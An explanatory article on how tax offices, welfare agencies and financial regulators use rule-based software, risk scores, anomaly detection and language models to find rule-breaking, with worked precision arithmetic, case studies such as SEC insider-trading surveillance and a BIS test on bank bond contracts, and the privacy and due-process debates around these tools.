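# Risks when oversight bodies use AI to police the systems they oversee

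## How oversight bodies use software to find rule-breaking

An oversight body is a public authority, or an organisation acting for one, that checks whether people, firms or systems follow rules. Examples include tax offices, welfare agencies and financial regulators. They have far more cases than staff, so they use software to choose which cases to examine more closely, and sometimes to impose penalties. The software may be a short program that compares two lists of incomes, or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Either can process millions of records quickly, which makes it useful but also means that a single fault can affect everyone on file.

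### Who checks whom

An oversight body's supervised parties are the people, firms or systems it checks. A tax office checks that individuals and companies declare their income and pay what they owe. A welfare agency checks that claimants qualify for a benefit and receive the right amount. Financial regulators watch banks, insurers, brokers and traders on behalf of customers, who would find it too costly to monitor these firms and traders themselves (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, *Making suptech work*, 2025). Some oversight bodies are not part of government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, is a self-regulatory organisation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it in turn.

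Tax offices adopted AI early for the public sector. According to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), over 90% of the 50-odd tax administrations in its forum were using or implementing AI in 2023, up from over 40% in 2018. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) splits the 2023 figure into 69% that were using AI and 24% that were still implementing it. In the US, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the official list of AI projects at the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Part of that growth came from staff listing projects that already existed. Of the 43 projects aimed at tax compliance and fraud, only 18 were running.

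Financial regulators call their oversight software supervisory technology, or suptech, a term the Monetary Authority of Singapore coined in 2017. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a count of 171 authorities with live suptech tools by 2024, up from 54 in 2022, though few had made the tools integral to their work.

### From data to decision

When a café owner files a tax return, the tax office probably already knows a good deal about her business. The OECD's list of sources includes cash registers that transmit their takings, banks and card-payment firms, suppliers' electronic invoices, other government departments, foreign tax authorities, and whatever the business leaves on the internet and social media.

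Software then compares these records or scores them. It may use data matching, which compares records from different sources, such as the turnover she declared and the card payments her bank reported, to find people whose entries disagree. Or a statistical model may give her return a risk score, a number used to rank cases by how likely or how costly a breach is. Some offices use two tools in sequence. At the IRS, according to the news site FedScoop, one program flags a return and a machine-learning model then calculates the filer's risk score.

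The system flags a case if the figures differ by enough or the score is high enough. A flag means that the case deserves attention, but it does not prove a breach. Much of the harm in this field begins when an office treats a flag as proof.

No office can pursue every case its software flags, so someone has to choose which ones to pursue. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, describes one way of doing this in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). A model flags unusual corporate returns, staff review them, and the high-risk ones go to field offices only when those offices have people to examine them.

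The office may then ask the café owner for documents, open an audit, refuse a deduction or send a bill. But officials do not always follow the software's choice. The International Growth Centre, a development research organisation, reports that officials in Senegal were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had selected it than if an inspector had. The inspectors' picks also uncovered larger sums, so the officials may have had some reason to be reluctant.

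The café owner can respond with an explanation. For example, her card terminal may also have taken payments for her sister's bakery next door, which would explain the mismatch without any breach. If the office rejects her explanation, she can usually ask for a review, and after that go to a tribunal or court.

The office should feed what it learns back into the system, so that the system stops raising the kinds of flags that repeatedly turn up no violations. This last step is often weak. TIGTA found that the IRS's newer models did not always incorporate audit results. This is partly because the model that screens individual returns finishes its yearly run before most of the audits it prompted are over, and the corporate audits that closed in 2023 took more than a year on average. Staffing is another reason. IRS officials told the GAO that with fewer auditors, they would do fewer audits and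 have too little data to retrain the models when tax law changes.

### Four kinds of tool

The tools differ in how they arrive at a flag, and so in how they go wrong.

The oldest kind of detection software applies fixed rules, usually to matched data. An official decides in advance what counts as suspicious, such as a claimant whose employer reported more pay than the claimant did, and the program looks for it. Anyone with access can read the rule, and the same records always give the same answer. According to the OECD, more than 90% of tax administrations run electronic checks as part of the filing process. But a rule can flag people who did nothing wrong if the assumption behind it is false. For example, two records can disagree because they cover different months, or because they belong to two people with the same name.

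Some of the best-known failures of software used to find rule-breaking involved simple rules and no machine learning. One was Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from matched income records. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that governments automated decisions before AI arrived, and that a program that calculates a payment from a formula in a statute carries some of the same risks as a learned model.

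Analysts build a learned risk score by giving an algorithm past cases and their outcomes, instead of writing the rule themselves. The algorithm finds the combination of features that best predicts the outcome, a method called supervised learning. TIGTA gives the example of a model that, with enough examples of past commutes, predicts the length of a commute from the hour and the weather. In tax, the examples are old audits and the outcome is whether they turned up money. If inspectors spent years auditing mostly one sort of business, the examples will mostly concern that sort. The choice of what to predict also matters. The International Growth Centre describes machine learning in an Indian state that was good at spotting ghost firms but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the model predicted a stand-in that only loosely matched what officials could prove in law.

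Anomaly detection does not need data on past outcomes. The algorithm learns how current records normally relate to each other and picks out the ones that do not fit. The IRS's Line Anomaly Recommender does this for companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million. It scores each line of a return and then the whole return, so it also produces a risk score, but one that measures how unusual the return is rather than how closely it resembles those of past offenders. The method suits market surveillance because trading data is plentiful and orderly. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* describes an SEC system that looks for unusual patterns and relationships among traders. But unusual is not the same as illegal. A firm that has just sold its only factory will file an unusual return, while an offence that a whole industry commits will look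 normal. It is unclear how often the IRS's tool is right, since TIGTA found that the division running it had no specific data on the audits that followed.

Large language models can process text that the other tools handle badly, such as auditors' reports and board minutes. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities early that year. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision. Twelve of them already had it in use, mostly to draft, summarise and translate. These counts are probably well out of date by now. The more ambitious projects came closer to judging firms. One authority had built a tool that sorts payment companies' yearly compliance reports by level of compliance, which helps supervisors decide which companies to examine and which to take enforcement action against. Another was working on a tool to estimate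 from board minutes how far a single director dominates a bank's board. These models can state things that their documents do not contain and, unlike fixed rules, can give different answers to the same question.

### Choosing a case and deciding it

Any of these tools can either pick cases for a person to investigate or impose the consequence itself. The term "automated decision-making" covers both uses and everything between them. The Parliament of Australia's definition includes software that helps establish the facts, software that recommends an outcome, and software that makes the decision.

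Most of the AI that the IRS uses against non-compliance and fraud only gives a score or a recommendation, the GAO found, and an official decides whether to open an audit. Brazil's central bank uses a tool called ADAM in a similar way. It can check up to three million loans and other credit exposures to find those where a bank may have set aside too little for losses. Supervisors then consider the results, according to Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, who add that supervisors should make the final decision and be able to explain it. But tax authorities already commonly use software that acts alone, mostly for narrow and well-defined risks. The OECD's examples include "automatically denying a claim" and issuing a letter.

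The same mistake does more harm when a tool decides a case than when it only selects one for checking. If it wrongly selects the café owner, she loses some days and perhaps an accountant's fee, and the office wastes an auditor's time. If it wrongly decides against her, she loses money at once and has to fight to get it back. The distinction isn't always clear, though. A letter that announces a debt unless the recipient disproves it is formally an inquiry, but for somebody who no longer has the payslips it works as a decision. Review by an official is also little protection if the official approves whatever the screen shows, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

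### How many flags are right

Suppose a welfare agency receives 1,000,000 claims and 2% of them are wrong. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that involve a breach. The agency's tool catches 90% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones.

The tool catches 18,000 of the 20,000 wrong claims. The 2,000 it misses are false negatives. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 correct claims, which adds 49,000 false positives, or flags on cases where nothing is wrong. Of its 67,000 flags, 18,000 are right. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that involve a real breach, is therefore about 27%, which means nearly three out of four people it flags have done nothing wrong.

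The reason is that the correct claims outnumber the wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of correct cases wrongly flagged, then precision is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the same tool and the same million claims, the result moves a long way as the base rate changes:

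| Share of claims that are wrong | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |

So an agency that tests a tool on files that are already suspicious, a fifth of them bad, will see it do well, and may be surprised when it does worse on everybody. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. At a 2% base rate, this tool gives the right answer on 94.9% of claims, but a tool that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

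Catching more wrong claims would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 29% even if the tool found all 20,000. Halving the share of correct claims it flags, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise precision to 42%. Running a second check on the flagged claims alone, with the tool's original error rates, would raise it to about 87% but miss another 1,800 wrong claims. Both figures hold only if the second check's mistakes are independent of the first tool's.

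Real agencies seldom publish the precision of their flags. The closest available figure is the share of audits that change the tax bill, which averaged about 60% across 40 countries in 2023, according to the OECD, with wide variation between them. That is far better than 27%, but it covers only cases that an office went on to audit, often after staff had removed weak flags, and it includes honest mistakes. The IRS uses the share of audits that find nothing to change, the "no-change rate", as a key measure of how well it selects returns. TIGTA reports that when the IRS piloted a new model for choosing individual returns, the model brought in more tax per hour of audit work but also raised the no-change rate, and for that reason managers had not decided whether to deploy it. An office that cares mostly about revenue might accept that trade-off, though people audited needlessly might object.

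False negatives are harder to count because nobody checks the cases that weren't flagged. The usual remedy is to audit cases chosen at random, which shows what the targeting missed and gives an estimate of the base rate of rule-breaking. Without random audits, an office knows at best how many of its flags were right.

### What people disagree about

People dispute whether oversight bodies should use these tools, even though the arithmetic is not controversial. The dispute centers on four questions. How accurate are the tools in practice, and who is wrongly flagged? How much more data is collected once there is a system that uses it? Can a person accused by an automated system find out the grounds for the accusation and contest them? When a tool fails, does anyone notice, particularly if it was checking another AI system?

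## The case that oversight bodies need AI

The people who run oversight bodies mostly defend using AI by pointing to their workload. Firms produce more records than supervisors can read, and Gambacorta and colleagues argue that supervision methods "designed for simpler times" can't keep pace. Jean-Paul Servais, board chair of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, said in 2026 that suptech was becoming "an essential part of modern securities regulation", according to Disruption Banking. Defenders add that firms already use AI, and that inspectors who can't target their checks bother honest people and miss dishonest ones.

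### More records than readers

Regulators created some of the extra data themselves. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* recounts that they made firms report much more after the 2008 financial crisis, which also increased the work of analysing the reports. CGAP, a partnership housed at the World Bank that promotes access to finance, thinks the strain is greatest in poorer countries. Mongolia's financial regulator still runs core tasks in Excel. "We continually face resource constraints," one of its officials, Batchimeg Batbold, told Wellington and Resch in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*.

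Regulators in rich countries are short of staff too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US derivatives markets, ended 2025 with 21% fewer staff than its average over the previous ten years. By then its newer markets, in cryptocurrency and bets on future events, had grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a week, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). The agency's chairman has since said it is building AI to police its markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*, though the SEC (2026) says it also hired technologists and data specialists.

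These cases support the workload argument but also complicate it. A former CFTC enforcement lawyer told NPR that the departures were no coincidence, because the Trump administration had campaigned on being friendlier to the crypto industry. The agency's enforcement actions fell much further than its staff numbers, to nearly 80% below the ten-year average in 2025. More flags won't lead to more cases if an agency's leaders want fewer, and someone still has to investigate each flag.

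Financial firms are ahead of their regulators in adopting AI. About 40% of firms have reached an advanced stage of adoption, against 20% of regulators, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 organisations. This gap alone doesn't show that a regulator needs AI to check every firm that uses it. Four of the five most common uses in the industry were back-office jobs, and if a bank's staff write software with AI, a supervisor can still examine the bank in much the same way as before. The case for regulators using AI is stronger where AI lets a firm make more decisions than people could sample, for example on loans or trades.

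### How many authorities use the tools

Supervisory technology (suptech) is already widespread by one much-quoted count, though the tools counted need not involve AI. The State of SupTech Report 2025, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab produces with a partner firm, found 197 financial authorities in 140 countries with at least one live tool. CGAP's summary says that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% elsewhere use "AI-powered" suptech, but the body of the text gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind.

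The growth from 54 authorities in 2022 also needs careful reading, because some of it may come from the Lab reaching more authorities. The Lab doesn't follow one fixed group from year to year. Its 2024 edition drew on 228 authorities over three years, 139 of them surveyed in 2024, according to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse*.

The steepest increase appears in a survey by the trade journal Central Banking. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that more than 75% of supervisors use AI, up from 24.2% a year earlier. The exact 2026 figure is slightly lower, at 74.3% (26 of 35 institutions), because 25.7% reported no AI use. The 24.2% figure matches eight of the 33 institutions that answered the suptech questions in the journal's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* (2025).

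If the same 33 institutions answered again along with two newcomers, at least 16 of them adopted AI within a year. But the two groups may overlap much less, and in samples this small, a few different respondents would change the percentage a lot. The 2026 group also included 28 central banks and only seven other bodies, according to Central Banking's *Non-central bank authorities tend to supervise non-banks* (2026). So the increase is believable, but its size is uncertain.

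How the institutions use AI matters more here than whether they have it. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026) reports that the most common uses in the 2026 group were summarising and preparing documents, and that 45.7% used AI to analyse data. An even smaller share of regulators use AI to look for misconduct.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
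| State of SupTech 2025, as CGAP reports it | Authorities in 140 countries | At least one live suptech tool, AI or not | 197 authorities |
| Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024 survey data | 76 authorities | A fully deployed AI tool | 6.6% |
| Central Banking, 2025 | About 33 institutions | Any use of AI in supervision | 24.2% |
| Central Banking, 2026 | 35 institutions | Any use of AI in supervision | 74.3% |
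| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | 130 regulators | AI for market surveillance and misconduct, in a pilot or live | 31% |

The 6.6% is five authorities, and the share rises to 41% if those still exploring or piloting AI are included. Prenio found that even among authorities that had generative AI in use in early 2025, only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. Some authorities now plan to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

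### How US regulators look for insider trading

Regulators have used such software longest in market surveillance, an example that defenders often cite. Insider trading means trading a company's shares using important information that the public doesn't have, in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. The law firm Brooks Pierce explains that insider trading cases used to begin mainly with a whistleblower, a suspicious activity report or a referral from a self-regulatory organisation such as an exchange, because those organisations held the trading data.

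The older way of searching starts from an event. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, watches for news that sharply moves a company's share price, such as a takeover. Its software then checks who traded the company's shares, options or bonds before the announcement. A FINRA official told Markets Media that his staff look for unusual prices or volumes, compare them with the timeline of trades, and map the relationships between the people who made money.

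If the trading looks suspicious, FINRA opens an investigation and asks the companies for the names of people who knew about the deal in advance. Staff compare those names with the traders and refer promising matches to the SEC or the police. Karen Braine, who runs FINRA's insider trading detection, writes in *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* that FINRA made more than 450 such referrals in 2023. She describes a case in which surveillance led to the inquiry, but the decisive evidence was a confession prompted by a FINRA letter. After BP bought TravelCenters, whose shares rose by over 70%, FINRA wrote to both companies. A BP manager who had worked on the deal mentioned the letter to her husband, Tyler Loudon. A week later he confessed to her that he had bought TravelCenters shares before the deal. She told her supervisor, and BP's lawyers told FINRA. Loudon pleaded guilty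 and agreed to give up $1.7 million.

The SEC has added a method of detecting insider trading that starts with the traders. Daniel Hawke, a former chief of its Market Abuse Unit, describes it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019). A system called ARTEMIS combines about 10 billion records of share and option trades and ranks trades on several measures. Staff look for people whose trading is "improbably successful" across many companies over time, and for groups who repeatedly trade in the same companies.

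Success alone doesn't prove much, because there are so many traders. Suppose a million people each bet on ten company announcements, with an even chance of being right each time. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about 977 will do so by luck. A regulator that charged them all would accuse hundreds of innocent people. It therefore also needs evidence that luck doesn't explain, usually a shared source of information. In the case of Fei Yan, staff found profitable trades in deals on which the law firm where his wife worked had advised. They traced the trades to him even though he had used an account in another name. Before one trade, he had allegedly searched the internet for how the SEC detects unusual trading.

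The SEC used this method on a larger scale in a 2026 case. It charged 21 people over trading ahead of more than a dozen deals, which it alleges began with a corporate lawyer who passed on what he learned about mergers. Freshfields' *From Patterns to Proof* (2026) reports that staff linked the participants' accounts, relationships and payments to one another. The law firm argues that the SEC now uses such patterns to prove intent as well as to find suspects. If so, the accused have more reason to ask how the software found the pattern.

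Different kinds of market manipulation leave different traces. In spoofing, a trader enters large orders, waits for the price to respond, and cancels them before anyone can trade against them. In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, which makes a share look more heavily traded than it is. To detect spoofing, software needs data on cancelled orders as well as completed trades. US regulators get both from a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

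It is hard to say how well any of this works. Hawke notes that the SEC doesn't disclose the measures ARTEMIS uses to rank traders. Braine gives the number of referrals, but not how many alerts FINRA's staff dismissed first or how many referrals ended in charges. Neither estimates how much insider trading goes unnoticed. The successes are real but selected, since regulators announce the cases they bring and not the alerts that proved useless. By late 2016, nine insider trading cases had started from data analysis, about 7% of those the SEC had filed since 2014, according to the Taipei Times (2016). The share may well be higher now.

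### A language model compares contracts with the rules

Trading records are numerical, but much of supervision consists of reading. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) tested whether a language model could take over the first pass of that reading. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper in August.

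The documents concern Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which normally pay interest like other bonds. When a bank is in serious trouble, it can stop paying interest, and the bond loses its value or turns into shares, so investors absorb part of the loss. A bank may count the bond towards its required capital only if the contract follows rules on when and how this happens. Supervisors therefore have to check the terms in a long prospectus against a long set of rules. Most differences are harmless details, but a few change how a rule works.

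An analyst gives the model the full text of the rules and the prospectus, along with a fixed set of instructions. The model must pair clauses that deal with the same requirement, quote both word for word, and explain any difference that would matter in a crisis. It may not use outside knowledge or skip findings that seem minor. It sorts each difference into one of five types, which Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil illustrate in *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*.

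| Type | What the prospectus does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Adds a condition that the rule lacks | The rule mentions public support of any kind, the prospectus only support that improves the bank's capital |
| Expansion | Goes further than the rule | The rule applies losses to the sum invested, the prospectus also to unpaid interest |
| Omission | Leaves out part of the rule | The rule demands action without delay and within a month, the prospectus only within a month |
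| Ambiguity | Allows more than one reading | The rule makes a loss permanent with one narrow exception, the prospectus may allow temporary losses more broadly |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with the rule | The prospectus makes shareholders bear losses first, which the rule does not require |

Because a language model's answers vary, the researchers ran every comparison five times, and no run had access to the others' results. They merged findings that meant the same thing and ranked them by how many runs had produced them, from most to fewest. The supervisor gets this list and decides whether each difference is allowed and whether it matters.

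They applied this to ten of Europe's largest banks (six from the EU, three British and one Swiss) using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The model returned 576 findings, which merged into 193 distinct ones. Of these, 45 appeared in all five runs, 34 in four and 56 in only one. The researchers kept the 79 that appeared in at least four runs, or about eight per bank. Roughly two thirds concerned the events that trigger losses, where a badly worded clause could do the most damage.

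Nobody has reported how many of the 79 a lawyer would consider important, so the precision of the list is unknown. Ranking by repetition doesn't settle this. It filters out random slips, but a model that misreads a clause for some stable reason will repeat the mistake in all five runs and rank it at the top. Because the runs tend to go wrong on the same clauses, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent readers. A real divergence that appeared in only one run would rank near the bottom.

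### Two cases that had already gone wrong

Perez-Cruz and colleagues tested whether the method finds differences that matter by trying it on two banks whose AT1 contract wording had led to legal disputes.

Swiss rules required that investors in AT1 bonds take losses before the bank received public support. Credit Suisse's 2014 prospectus added that the support had to improve the bank's capital, or be about to. In March 2023 the bank received emergency cash loans. The Swiss regulator treated this as enough and ordered the bank to wipe out AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Bondholders went to court, and the case continues. In all five runs, the model flagged the prospectus's added condition as narrowing the rule.

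Yes Bank in India had issued three such bonds. The 2013 contract made shareholders bear losses first, as the rules then required. India's central bank dropped that requirement in 2015, and the bonds issued in 2016 and 2017 followed the new rules. When the bank failed in 2020, investors in the two later bonds lost 84 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion, while the 2013 bond survived. The model compared all three bonds with the rules in force in 2020. It flagged the 2013 wording as a contradiction in every run and did not flag the other two bonds for this problem.

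These disputes might have been in the model's training data, so the researchers removed names and dates. In a second check, they left the names in and edited the prospectus to match the rule, then restored it and edited the rule to match the prospectus, running the comparison again after each edit. In both cases, the finding disappeared after either edit, whereas a model repeating a famous story would still have reported it.

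This shows that the method can find a clause of the right kind in a long document, and that it works only when the clause is there. It doesn't entirely rule out help from memory. If the model recognised Credit Suisse from other features of the text, memory could have led it to the right place, and it would still have found nothing once the researchers removed the difference.

Tests on known disasters also can't show how often the method misses important differences. The researchers chose two cases in which a difference had become notorious, and such differences may be easier to spot than most. Two successes are also weak evidence, since a tool that caught only half of all important differences would pass both tests a quarter of the time, and one that caught 22% would pass both about 5% of the time. The tests don't give a false alarm rate either. The researchers knew which finding they were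 looking for, whereas a supervisor in 2014 would have had to pick it out of a list without knowing that Credit Suisse would collapse. In the Indian case there was nothing to find in 2013, because the contract followed the rules then in force. The method would have helped only if someone had run it again after the rules changed.

Perez-Cruz and colleagues accept much of this. They write that before using the method routinely, authorities should test it on documents that experts have assessed independently, and measure how many top-ranked findings matter and how many important differences the list omits.

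### Compared with a lottery, and with people

Defenders reply that a tool doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than checking claims at random. In the earlier example of an imaginary welfare agency, 2% of a million claims were wrong, and the tool was right about 18,000 of the 67,000 it flagged. If staff checked 67,000 random claims instead, they would find about 1,340 wrong ones and trouble 65,660 honest claimants. To find 18,000 wrong claims this way, they would have to check 900,000, including 882,000 correct ones. So even a tool that is mistaken about most of the people it flags can spare many others a check. However, a tool may burden the same people year after year, whereas random checks spread the burden evenly.

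Some of the best real-world evidence for targeting comes from workplace safety inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, listed workplaces with high injury rates but had too few inspectors to visit them all, so it chose some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

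The three economists then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented if it had chosen which workplaces to inspect differently. It could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would probably prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The economists valued the gain at up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

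The 9% figure is reliable because inspections were assigned at random. The doubling is an estimate because OSHA never used the model to choose workplaces. If it had, employers who knew that reported injuries attracted inspectors might have reported fewer. Employers record injuries whether or not an inspector comes, so safety regulators can also train a model on workplaces that nobody visited. Tax offices lack this advantage because most tax evasion comes to light only through an audit.

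Models used to choose which cases to inspect make mistakes and can pick up prejudices from old data. Their defenders argue that inspectors who choose cases from experience also have blind spots and favourites, and rarely leave a record that anyone could test. An auditor can run a model on the same files twice, changing one detail about a claimant to see whether the score moves, which is hard to do with an inspector's hunch. CGAP lists finding supervisors' unconscious biases among the uses of AI.

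That is a good reason to judge software against the people it would replace rather than against perfection. The software may still do worse than those people, as it did against inspectors in Senegal's tax offices.

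## The cases for refusing automated oversight, for limiting it, and for doubting its assurances

Software can search everybody's records, including those of the great majority whom nobody suspects. No inspector would have carried out such searches, so defenders leave them out when they compare software with the inspectors it would replace. Civil liberties groups think governments should not conduct these searches, however accurate the software is. Royal commissions, ombudsmen and some legislators would allow them under legal conditions. Some economists who want regulators to use AI doubt that regulators can tell from its results whether it is working.

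### Searching everyone to find a few

A British law passed in December 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the welfare ministry, send a bank an "eligibility verification notice". The bank must then search for accounts that receive certain benefits and meet the department's criteria, such as savings above a set amount, and report the matches. About 9.4 million people, or one in eight, receive these benefits, according to Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025). The department can't look inside the accounts itself, as Flanagan explains in *Can the DWP really check your bank account?*, and the banks pass on only limited information.

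Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, objects that the new rules let the department search before it has grounds for suspicion. Under the older rules, the department could ask for a person's transactions if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that person of fraud. In *UK faces another Post Office Horizon scandal*, the group argues that the change makes every claimant a "suspect-by-default" and reverses the presumption of innocence.

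Strictly speaking, that presumption is a rule for criminal trials, and a bank's report does not convict anyone. The argument works better as one about searches, that the state should have a reason to look at a particular person before it does. According to the legal charity JUSTICE's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill 2025*, the same law requires officials to have reasonable suspicion before they enter and search premises, but lets them demand bank data without any.

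Making the tool more accurate doesn't remove this objection. At the imaginary welfare agency with a million claims, 20,000 of them wrong, a perfect tool would flag only those 20,000. But it would still have searched the records of 980,000 honest people, none of whom would count as a false positive.

Defenders can reply that a program that only compares a balance with a limit hardly intrudes on anyone, since no official reads the records that don't match. They can add that such checks aren't new. Big Brother Watch itself notes that the UK tax office already passes banking data to the DWP every year. The group mentions this to show that the new power is unnecessary, but the transfers also suggest that the old rules protected claimants' privacy less than the campaign implies.

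The group also objects on practical grounds. It calculates from government estimates that the power would bring in about £133 million a year after costs, less than 1.4% of what the department loses to fraud and error. The responsible minister conceded that people could escape detection by spreading their savings across several banks, so the searches might mostly catch claimants who had made honest mistakes. But by the same estimates, the power would save £180 million a year at a cost of about £47 million, or nearly £4 for every pound spent, which a finance ministry would probably consider a good return.

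### Why the poor are searched most

Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, made the welfare-rights version of the argument to the General Assembly. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) argues that governments impose intrusions on benefit claimants that better-off people would never accept, and that claimants are in no position to refuse, since those who need the money to eat must give up their privacy to get it.

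Alston also thinks that governments often exaggerate welfare fraud, and that searching for it can create what looks like evidence of it. Benefit rules are confusing, and many apparent frauds are mistakes that people couldn't correct. A claimant who has to report every change in her hours, rent and household has many more chances to contradict herself than someone who files one tax return a year. If an agency keeps all her answers and searches them for inconsistencies, it will probably find some, even if she is honest.

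Agencies also choose what to search for. Big Brother Watch points out that the DWP underpaid claimants by a record £4.2 billion in 2023–24, yet the department wants to use the bank searches only to find people who may be getting too much. Alston says the technology could greatly improve poor people's lives, and he wants governments to design it around claimants' standard of living instead of fraud and savings. But he supported the legal challenge to SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that a court later stopped.

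### The same objection from the libertarian right

The New Civil Liberties Alliance, an American legal group that sues to limit the power of government agencies, makes a similar case on behalf of investors. It wants a court to shut down the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US regulators' shared trading database, which it calls a "seize-first, search-later scheme". "Even Congress cannot authorize this panopticon," one of its lawyers says in *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026).

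Alston wants a more generous welfare state and tighter regulation of technology companies, while the Alliance wants weaker agencies. They would disagree about most of what government does, but both object when it collects data on people it has no reason to suspect. Their agreement makes the objection harder to dismiss as a way of protecting benefit cheats or inside traders.

The libertarian case also shows a limit to the argument from equality. If the only thing wrong with searching claimants' accounts were that investors' accounts weren't searched as closely, a government could fix the problem by searching investors' accounts too. The Alliance's clients are complaining about something close to that kind of search. So the claim that the poor suffer most strengthens the case for refusal but isn't enough to justify refusal by itself.

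The opponents differ in how absolute they are. The Alliance says nothing the SEC could do would make its database constitutional. Big Brother Watch accepts that the DWP should investigate suspects. It wanted Parliament to reject the bank searches altogether, but it also backed amendments in case Parliament did not. These would have required the department to tell people about a flag, barred it from treating the flag as grounds for suspicion, and required an experienced official to review it.

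### Automation under conditions

Those fallback amendments are close to what supporters of conditional automation want everywhere. In their view, the harm comes from using software without legal authority, without testing it, or without a way for people to get mistakes corrected. Refusing to automate would also have drawbacks. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, told her colleagues that good automation handles routine decisions faster and more consistently than people do, and leaves officials more time for cases that need judgement.

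The fullest statement of this position comes from Australia, because of Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. One is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this recommendation, departments should tell the public in plain language when they automate decisions, give the people affected a clear path to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Another is that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated systems for technical soundness, fairness and bias.

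Neither recommendation mentions letting officials override the software or testing its accuracy. The commission wrote elsewhere that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre", as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Some of its other recommendations matter as much for a scheme like Robodebt. The commission said that officials who propose a new policy should state whether it needs a change in the law, and that the welfare agency should generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it.

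Chaney has turned these ideas into more definite rules, which she first set out in March 2026. The table compares the commission's conditions with those Chaney (2026) proposes in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*.

| Condition | Robodebt commission | Chaney's policy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A consistent legal framework, and a statement on whether each new policy needs a change in the law | A binding statute, and a risk assessment before launch that may rule a use out |
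| Tested accuracy | Written reasons for the assumptions behind compliance schemes | Tests before launch, with published results, and regular tests afterwards |
| Human override | A design principle, not a specific recommendation | For high-risk uses, an official must check the result and may change it |
| Notice and review | Plain-language information on websites and a clear path to review | Notice to each person, reasons, a fast internal review and an outside review |
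| Outside audit | A new or existing body with power to monitor and audit | An independent body that enforces the whole framework |

In September 2026 she introduced a bill based on the paper. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, would oversee a public register of automated systems, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The government is drafting its own safeguards and is unlikely to support the bill.

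The paper covers all automation, not only AI. Australia's existing mandatory policy applies only to AI, so it would not have covered Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules.

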